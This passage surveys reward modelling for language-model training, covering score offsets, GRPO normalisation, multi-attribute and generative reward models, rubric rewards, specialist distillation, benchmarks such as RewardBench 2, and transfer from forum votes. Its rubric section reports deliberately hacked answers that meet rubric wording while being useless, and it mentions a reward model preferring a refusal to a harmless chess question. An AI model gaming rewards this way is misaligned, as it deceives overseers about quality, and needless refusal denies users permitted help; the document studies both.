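As Rafailov and colleagues showed, adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the preferences a reward model predicts. If annotators preferred response w to response l, the offset cancels out of the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big([r(x,w)+c(x)]-[r(x,l)+c(x)]\big) = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,w)-r(x,l)\big)$$

Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy, because normalizing the probabilities for each prompt cancels the offset. Offsets matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the highest-scoring 30% of a large collection of responses as training data.

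*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this use on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each scored all the responses, and the top 30% by each model's scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The top 30% by these adjusted scores had average ratings 0.07 to 0.33 lower.

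The offsets therefore carried useful information, although the loss does not determine them. The three models trained on pairwise comparisons lost about twice as much as the three trained on ratings. The offsets are probably informative because one network scores every prompt, so a flaw it learns to penalise in one comparison lowers its scores wherever that flaw appears. The test did not compare task families, and a story and a bug fix share fewer flaws than two chat replies do.

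Training on ratings does determine the offset. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared difference between scores and ratings splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2, \qquad e_j = r_j-h_j$$

Here h is a rating and a bar marks an average. Adding an offset changes only the last term. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without that term, the larger model trained with it chose responses rated 0.12 points higher than its counterpart did. It was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% accuracy against 76.1%).

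Another remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. But annotators have no obvious standard for comparing responses as different as a bug fix and a bedtime story.

### How the spread of scores steers training

The gaps between scores do affect the policy, and some task families have wider gaps than others. The Bradley–Terry model sets each gap according to how consistently annotators choose the same response. Suppose that for both bug fixes and stories, the starting model writes a better and a worse response equally often. Annotators prefer the better bug fix 90% of the time but the better story only 60% of the time. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy changes as follows:

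| | Bug fixes | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' preference for the better response | 90% | 60% |
| Score gap | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Better responses before training | 50% | 50% |
| Better responses after training | 98.8% | 69.2% |
| KL distance from the starting model | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Training multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is 81 for bug fixes and 2.25 for stories. Under the same penalty, the policy therefore moves about eight times as far on bug fixes as on stories. The developer would have to lower β for stories to about 0.09 to move the policy equally far on both.

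A larger change can be sensible where people agree more, but the spread also depends on how developers collect and filter the data. For example, the filter used for HelpSteer3 can turn a three-to-two split between annotators into a clear win, which would widen the gaps between stories even if readers' preferences stayed the same.

GRPO removes these differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, in groups of four responses, two better and two worse, the better bug fixes might score 1.10 above their group's average and the better stories 0.20 above theirs. The standard deviations are also 1.10 and 0.20, so dividing by them gives every better response +1 and every worse one −1. GRPO normally applies the KL penalty separately, without dividing it, so the rewards for both families now have the same weight relative to the penalty.

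The division can also magnify noise. Four stories with scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02 would produce the same +1 and −1, even if the 0.02 difference meant nothing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy, but had little effect on mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1.

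With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives hard tasks more relative weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a prompt with pass rate p gets a weight of about √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it. A task that the policy passes 2% of the time has 28% of the weight of one it passes half the time with the division, and 8% without it. The weights are still unequal, as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, and groups with moderate pass rates still contribute most.

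GRPO's division by the standard deviation also doesn't balance several rewards for the same response, because GRPO adds them up first. If a test gives 0 or 1 and a reward model's scores range over ten points, the total depends mostly on the reward model's score. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the reward with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation too. The training method in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, using averages and standard deviations that stay fixed throughout training.

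### One pooled model or two

The simplest design is a scalar reward model trained on preference data from every family of tasks. It takes little compute to run, and families with little data can benefit from what the model learns from the others. But it outputs only a single score, so a developer can't tell whether a high score reflects correct code or long comments.

Pooling comparisons is hardest when two sets of annotators prefer opposite answers. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the more detailed answer may win a comparison on helpfulness and lose one on harmlessness. This explains how a reward model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one kind of comparison could do much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both kinds worked, probably because the prompt usually shows which standard applies, but prompts that only sound dangerous remain difficult.

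Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety models for Llama 2-Chat. Each also learned from some of the other's data. A 10% share of helpfulness data particularly improved the safety model on pairs in which both responses were safe. The final models matched annotators' choices at these rates:

| Reward model | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
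| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The safety model was only 1.7 points better than the helpfulness model on safety comparisons, but 4.4 points better on pairs that annotators had marked as significantly different. Without a single model trained on all the same data for comparison, these figures can't show how much Meta gained by using separate models.

To combine the scores, Meta used the safety score if a prompt was marked as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. It also rescaled the result to keep it in balance with the KL penalty. Under this rule, a small change in a response's safety score can change which of the two scores is used. The approach also becomes harder to manage with many task families, since each new reward model needs its own data and a rule for when to use it.

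### Several scores and a gate

A single network can instead score several qualities and change their weights to suit the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model of this kind called ArmoRM. It produces 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

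$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

where g is a weight, r an attribute score and λ the size of a correction for wordiness. The correction is there because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. The team chose each λ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

Suppose there were only two attributes, and a response scored 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for safety. On an algebra question, the gate might put 90% of the weight on correctness, for a total of 0.83. On a question about mixing chemicals, it might put 80% on safety, and the same two scores would give 0.34.

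The team started from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and left its main network unchanged. They fitted the attribute scores to ratings from eight datasets, then trained the gate on pairwise comparisons from ten datasets. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the original model scored 83.6 and the new model scored 89.0. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning tasks but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gate's own contribution is unknown, because the new parts also learned from additional data and the comparison includes no version with fixed weights.

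ArmoRM can only weigh qualities that somebody has rated, so the gate can't give any weight to a story's voice or surprise if no dataset scores them. The correction for wordiness also works only on average. Scores could still favour long code and short stories if the two effects cancelled out in the reference data. ArmoRM was meant to be a reward model that people could understand, but *reward-lens* (2026) notes that its changing weights make it misleading to describe the whole model by one overall direction of preference.

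Ratings of separate attributes are also scarcer than choices between responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026) by training one network on both kinds of data, which can come from different prompts. One output layer learns from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and another learns to predict attribute ratings. Both losses update the shared network.

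Joint training improved the attribute scores most. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on about 20,000 rated responses scored 66.0 on RewardBench, and the version trained jointly on those ratings and 40,000 comparisons scored 79.9. In a smaller model, joint training also raised the score of the output layer for comparisons from 64.2 to 71.0, with the largest gain on safety. However, with a larger but machine-rated dataset, it lowered the attribute scores' accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 65.1% to 61.0%.

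Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained policies on prompts from a different source than the reward model's data. Quality kept rising under the joint reward model, while some earlier designs led to over-optimisation. However, another reward model judged quality, not people. Their mathematical argument for joint training assumes that attribute ratings generally rise with overall preference. This is plausible for correctness but less so for verbosity, which one family of tasks may reward and another penalise.

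### Reward models that write their own principles

A generative reward model can write its own criteria for each request instead of using a fixed list of attributes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which takes a prompt and one or more responses. It first writes principles for judging that request, then critiques the responses against them and scores each response from 1 to 10. For a bug fix, one principle might be that the function must handle an empty list. For a bedtime story, one might be that the ending should be calm.

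Training had two stages. In the first, the team sampled judgements from existing models and kept those that gave the highest score to the right response, leaving out cases that were too easy. In the second, it used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct result and −1 for an incorrect one. When there were several responses, the reward depended only on whether the best one got the highest score, so scores of 8 and 7 earned the same reward as 3 and 2. The training data also included single responses for which the model had to give the exact score. Only these examples tied the scores to a common standard.

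The model can judge the same responses several times, with different principles each time, and add up the scores. Two stories that both get 7 in one judgement might get 29 and 26 over four. A second reward model can discard the less reliable judgements before the scores are added. The team compared DeepSeek-GRM with a pooled scalar model that had the same starting model and all the training data it could use:

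| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference (people's votes) | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness (checkable answers) | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

The averages hide large differences between the two models. The scalar model was better on checkable answers, even when DeepSeek-GRM made 32 judgements, but much worse on RMB. A developer whose prompts are mostly mathematics might choose the scalar model, which also needs far less compute, or use neither and check the answers directly.

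Writing principles seems to help, since accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5 when the team removed that step. The quality of the principles matters too. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% when the team kept only those that had led to correct judgements. The team needed the right answers to select those principles, so the result shows how much good principles could help but doesn't provide a way to find them for a new request.

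### A rubric for each prompt

Developers can also write the criteria before the model generates any responses. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own rubric with weighted criteria, and a language model usually judges whether a response meets them. A verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric with one criterion, such as whether code passes its tests.

Rubrics often include negative criteria for errors. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, use the formula

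$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria the response meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 8 points for explaining when to seek urgent care and 5 for the correct dose of a medicine, and takes off 6 for an invented symptom. A response that explains when to seek care but invents a symptom scores (8 − 6)/13, or 0.15. The best possible score is 1 for every prompt, but scores still aren't comparable across families, because one rubric may be much harder to satisfy than another.

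Rubrics can combine checks by a program with judgement by a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that does this for tasks with images. If a criterion has a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. A model judges the other criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

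The main weakness of rubrics is that a policy can satisfy their wording without doing what the writer intended. If a criterion says that the answer "mentions warning signs", a response can earn the points without naming any. Dai and colleagues tested rubrics that a language model had written for medical tasks. They had a model read each rubric and write an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also wrote an answer that tried to be helpful, without seeing the rubric. They called a rubric hackable unless the second answer scored at least 0.20 higher than the first, and nearly 99% of the rubrics were hackable.

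This is a demanding test because only the writer of the dishonest answer saw the rubric. A policy in training doesn't see the rubric, but it can discover weaknesses by trial and error. A third of the exploits contained false content that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on loose wording.

The team repaired the rubrics by adding criteria that separated the honest answer from the useless one, and used the exploits to improve the instructions for writing later rubrics. On 525 tasks written by physicians, training with model-written tasks and unrepaired rubrics raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score by 1.8 points, while the full method raised it by 14.2. The search for exploits may account for only part of the larger gain. With a smaller model, a version of the method that improved tasks and rubrics without searching for exploits came within 2.7 points of the full method.

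### Training specialists and distilling them

Generative reward models can also get worse at one family of tasks while learning another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RM-OPD* with about 74,000 preference pairs, divided almost equally among mathematics, code and safety. Their reward models take a prompt with two responses, write a critique and name the better response. The usual training method is reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the data, with a reward for the correct verdict.

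The team added the families one at a time, then compared this training with its own method, which first trains specialists and then combines them. The figures below are average accuracies over four tests per family, for a starting model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | Method | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| One family each | Three specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
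| Mathematics and code | Mixed reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics and code | RM-OPD | 87.0 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| All three | Mixed reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| All three | RM-OPD | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

When safety data was added to the mixture, accuracy on mathematics fell by about 3 points under ordinary reinforcement learning and by 1 point under RM-OPD. Accuracy on code rose slightly under both.

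Su and colleagues attribute the loss to interference, which can also affect a policy trained on several families of tasks. If safety and mathematics data push the model's parameters in opposing directions, a training step that improves one can undo progress on the other. The reward makes this worse because it depends only on the verdict.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, one as a specialist and one as the first stage of the mixed series, scored 86.9 and 83.9 on mathematics. That difference is as large as the loss after adding safety, so some of the loss could come from variation between training runs or differences in their settings.

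RM-OPD trains the three specialists separately with GRPO, then uses on-policy distillation to teach their skills to one student model. The student starts from the original model and writes its own critiques. For each token, the method compares the probability that the student gave it with the probability that the relevant specialist would have given it. The training signal is

$$a = \log q(\text{token}) - \log p(\text{token})$$

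where q is the specialist's probability and p the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is 1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the signal is −2.30 and it becomes less likely. The student thus gets feedback on every step of its critique and not just on its verdict.

Critiques of mathematics were so long that they supplied 63% of all the tokens, compared with 15% for safety, so the team reweighted the signals to give each family an equal share. Without this change, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code, 2.5 points lower on safety, and almost the same on mathematics. The team also gave the specialists written criteria that the student never saw, such as checking code on unusual inputs. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points but made the critiques about a quarter longer.

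One of the team's examples is the question "What's the best way of destroying my opponent in chess?" One response refuses to help, and the other recommends controlling the centre and attacking. The model trained on the mixture preferred the refusal because it treated the question as hostile, while the student trained with RM-OPD preferred the advice.

On a wider set of 16 tests, the student averaged 76.1%, ahead of the specialists at 75.1% and mixed training at 72.7%. With a different starting model, the student averaged 75.4%, again ahead of mixed training at 71.5% but behind the specialists at 77.4%. In that case, combining the skills in one model still lowered the average score.

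Results outside the three training families were also mixed. On a creative-writing test that required the reward model to prefer the best response to every alternative, the student scored 52.3%, about 5 points more than the model from mixed training. On pairwise comparisons of creative writing from the same benchmark, the student scored 64.96% and the mixed-training model scored 67.72%. Neither model had trained on fiction, and better judgement of mathematics, code and safety did not reliably carry over to it.

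The method needs the specialists' token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models, and all the models must divide text into tokens the same way. Su and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 billion parameters. The student can learn a specialist's mistakes along with its skills. Each prompt also goes to just one specialist, so if a user asks for a program that scans a network for weak points, the code specialist may check whether the program works but not whose network it is.

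## Testing reward models on many kinds of task

Developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses already ranked by quality. The reward model scores a better and a worse response to each prompt. Its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the better response gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training a policy with every candidate reward model would take far longer, so a benchmark that predicts the result of that training is valuable.

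Some benchmarks include several worse responses per prompt. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90% of the time would put it first only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. Scores on pairs therefore aren't comparable with scores on larger sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% on the original RewardBench 2, but 90.1% when *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the sets into pairs and left out one of the six domains.

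### How the pairs decide what a benchmark measures

The benchmark's builders must decide what makes one response better, and that decision largely determines what the score means:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it settles which response is better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | Chat, reasoning, safety | Pairs built from existing tests | Leading models score about 94% |
| RM-Bench (2024) | Much the same, with varied length and formatting | Errors added to responses | Added errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
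| JudgeBench (2024) | Includes code and mathematics | Correctness | Only 42 coding pairs |
| PPE Correctness (2024) | Science, general knowledge, mathematics, code, instructions | Known answers and checks | Prompts come from public tests that developers also use |
| PPE Preference (2024) | Chatbot Arena conversations | Visitors' votes | Voters disagree and make mistakes |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | Six domains, described below | A different method for each domain | No separate domain for code, and none for agent work |

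RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for testing reward models on many kinds of task. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench with their scores on RewardBench 2. The scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for Malik and colleagues' own, possibly because the other developers had tuned their models to the older test.

Formatting can also inflate a reward model's score. RM-Bench controls for this with its hard pairs, in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on code comparisons did little better than guessing on the hard pairs, though it scored high on the easy ones. It would score well on any benchmark where good answers also tend to be long. RewardBench doesn't control for this, so a high score there could partly reflect a preference for formatting.

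A low score can reflect the benchmark's labels rather than a flaw in the reward model. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, no model, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 70% on PPE Preference. Each label in that benchmark records one visitor's vote, and no reward model could predict every vote when reasonable people disagree about which response is better.

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished requests from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. The scores below are for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model that had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' paper, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

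| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the worse responses | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answers | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | They help where they should refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
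| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers, set against several equally good ones | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The average does not show that Gemini was 12 points better at mathematics and 18 points worse at noticing off-topic answers. It also gives each domain the same weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Each domain needed its own way of establishing the right answer. For factuality, the team kept only prompts on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed around 30%. Reward models had more trouble with errors that models made naturally than with errors the team told a model to insert. For precise instructions, a program checked whether each response followed the instruction, and all four responses came from the same model so that differences in general quality would not decide the result.

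Although the team left out several contested kinds of request, the safety labels still depend on a policy judgement. In one example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts only the refusal as right. Another developer might prefer an answer that explained how to avoid infection.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model arbitrarily scores some correct answers much higher than others. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If red scores 3.0, green 1.2 and brown 1.0, the order is correct, but training would push the policy much harder towards red over green than towards green over brown.

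Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, or from closely related models. A benchmark that took most of its good responses from one model would give an advantage to reward models built on that model or a closely related one, so the team used responses from 20 models.

### When the right answer depends on the user

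In all these benchmarks, one response counts as better for everyone, or at least for a typical voter. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants.

Zhou and Li rewrote the requests in RMGAP so that each prompt states a preference for one of four response styles, and they paraphrased each rewritten prompt twice. The 1,097 sets of responses cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and the responses differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure.

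Of the 24 reward models tested, the best chose the suitable response in 70.0% of pairs. A different model, Qwen3-235B, did best at picking it out of all four responses, succeeding 49.3% of the time. When asked to rank all four, Qwen3-235B gave the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the best scalar model. An assistant trained on these unstable rankings could learn to respond to a user's wording more than to their needs.

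Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code answers in RMGAP's reasoning domain were correct, so the answers differ only in style. The reasoning scores therefore measure something quite different from RewardBench 2's mathematics scores. The best scalar model scored 65.9% on reasoning, lower than in any other domain. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and real users may express their preferences less clearly.

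*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real users' questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with criteria for what that user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, giving 2,830 pairs. Human raters scored the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the criteria and the second 1.4 to 1.5.

The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. The main test gave reward models no information about the user except the question, so they could do better than chance only because what one person wants often overlaps with what most people want, or because the preferred responses were better in general. Raters did score the rejected responses about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

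Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained another model to turn those questions into a short list of criteria, which restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Reward models seem to be more accurate when the user's preferences are stated than when they have to be inferred.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach beyond text, with 3,725 human-labelled pairs for nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion for choosing between the two responses. For example, an explanation of quantum superposition with equations is preferred if the reader is a researcher, but one that compares it to a spinning coin is preferred if the reader has no technical background. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right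 66.5% of the time when ties were allowed. Models did especially badly on generated audio, 3D objects and edited images.

### Whether a higher score gives a better policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it works in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills, then used each of 113 reward models to choose one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This is perhaps unsurprising, since picking the best of 16 finished responses is much like picking the best of four, as in the benchmark.

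A benchmark in the right language and with human labels may predict such choices better. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built CheemsBench from 2,492 Chinese prompts with five responses each. Annotators compared the responses three at a time. If they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the team treated all three as equal. The strongest existing reward models, which scored about 94% on RewardBench, got only about 75% of the pairs in CheemsBench right.

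Wen and colleagues then used 26 reward models to choose among 32 responses. On one English and two Chinese tests, the results correlated more strongly with CheemsBench scores than with RewardBench or RMB scores. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4o's weakened the correlation. The team did not train any policies with these reward models, so the experiment does not show whether CheemsBench also predicts the results of training.

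RewardBench 2 scores were a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had learned only by imitation, and it averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Five of the 17 results show the pattern:

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
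|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but it barely improved the policy. The one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's average by six points. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, but among the nine sound ones that came from the same model line as the policy and had trained on similar prompts, the results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7.

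The first and last rows are the most informative comparison, because those two reward models used the same data and training settings but different starting models. Even that difference was modest, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. The third row suggests that unfamiliar prompts also hurt, though less. All the experiments used one policy, and it remains unclear why model line has an effect. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

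Other studies also find that a reward model's accuracy is only weakly related to how much a policy improves when trained with it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The team used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true quality, but saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the results.

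Their explanation is that many ranking errors have little effect on training. Reinforcement learning generally makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose that average is 2.0, and a reward model gives 0.5 to a poor response and 0.8 to a slightly worse one. A benchmark counts this as a mistake, but training discourages both responses.

Some reward errors can even help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy that was much more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one. With accurate rewards of 0.8 for the mediocre answer and 1 for the best, the policy settled on the mediocre answer for a long time. With an incorrect reward of −1 for the mediocre answer, it moved straight to the best one. They also tried an accuracy measure that ignores errors on responses scoring below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training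 results better, but the correlations were still weak.

Lai and colleagues instead examined the reasoning that generative reward models produce. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder response, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on judgments like this may learn to use bullet points rather than to be kind.

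Two reward models in one study, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Gemini 3 Pro judged that RRM-32B had given the wrong reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B also came from the same model family as the policy, which may have helped.

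Across the seven reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with the policy's average performance at 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a verdict as right only if its reasons were also right raised the correlation to 0.92 or more. Much of this increase seems to come from RRM-32B. Without that model, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone and 0.81 to 0.92 when the reasons count too. Checking reasons still looks useful, but seven reward models are too few to show how much it adds.

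Ma and colleagues' evidence for their own benchmark is weaker still. The benchmark's ranking of six reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with the models' ranking in best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Correlations of this size often arise by chance with only six models. The policy was also small, with half a billion parameters.

The choice of reward model can matter more for some kinds of task than others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always give a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of general requests. The smallest reward model tended to make the policy's responses longer, while the largest kept their length much more stable. Training with the largest also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model changed code results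 by less than 1%.

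## How far a reward model carries over to new tasks

Developers rarely have preference data for everything that users ask of an assistant. They may have plenty for English chat but none for questions in Korean or for long essays. A reward model trained on one kind of task (the source) may also judge another kind (the target) well, which researchers call transfer. When this happens, developers can avoid collecting new comparisons for the target. Some studies have found that transfer works well, while others have found that reward models rely on quirks of their training data.

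### A head start from forum votes

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested preference model pre-training, an extra stage in which a reward model learns from a large public dataset before it learns from a small one for its actual task. The public data came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. For Wikipedia, they used edits that undid suspected vandalism and treated the repaired text as the better version.

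The team then trained the reward models on small datasets that had little in common with forums. The new tasks were comparing summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event, and judging moral questions. With 500 pairs from the new task, pre-training clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. Forum data therefore helped the models learn new tasks, but every model still trained on some examples of the new task, so the experiment does not show that forum data can replace them.

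The reward model carried over better to new tasks when the forum data was in a binary form. In the usual form, a pair trains the model to score answer A above answer B. The binary form turns each pair into two separate comparisons. A labelled "good" should score above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" should score above B labelled "good". Accuracy on the new tasks was on average 5 points higher with 500 pairs, and 2 points higher with 5,000, than after pre-training on the usual form.

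Pre-training on binary labels carried over to new tasks better than pre-training on rankings, which surprised some of the researchers because a reward model's purpose is to rank responses. They suggest that pre-training on rankings teaches the model to place every text on a scale, while a new task may need a very different order. For example, a reward model that has learned to rank long, detailed answers first must unlearn this before it can judge summaries. In the binary form, each comparison keeps the text the same and changes only the label, so the model doesn't learn an order between texts. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

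The team also tried replacing the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. Pre-training then helped more with continuations and somewhat more with summaries, perhaps because both of those tests contain text written by models.

### From a mathematics board to general preferences

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested transfer more directly for WorldPM, their reward models trained on forum votes. They trained copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 pairs each from different forums, then tested them on general benchmarks without any further training:

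| Training data | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics board | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

The reward model trained only on mathematics was almost as good as the one trained on the whole site, and better on RM-Bench. Both did much better than the one trained on Reddit, although Reddit's topics are much closer to everyday chat. A likely reason is that poor answers about mathematics have faults that would also spoil a chat reply, such as errors, missing steps or misread questions.

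The two Stack Exchange datasets are more similar than they sound, because much of the site is about programming or mathematics. The benchmarks mostly test whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained on votes on proofs could judge fiction.

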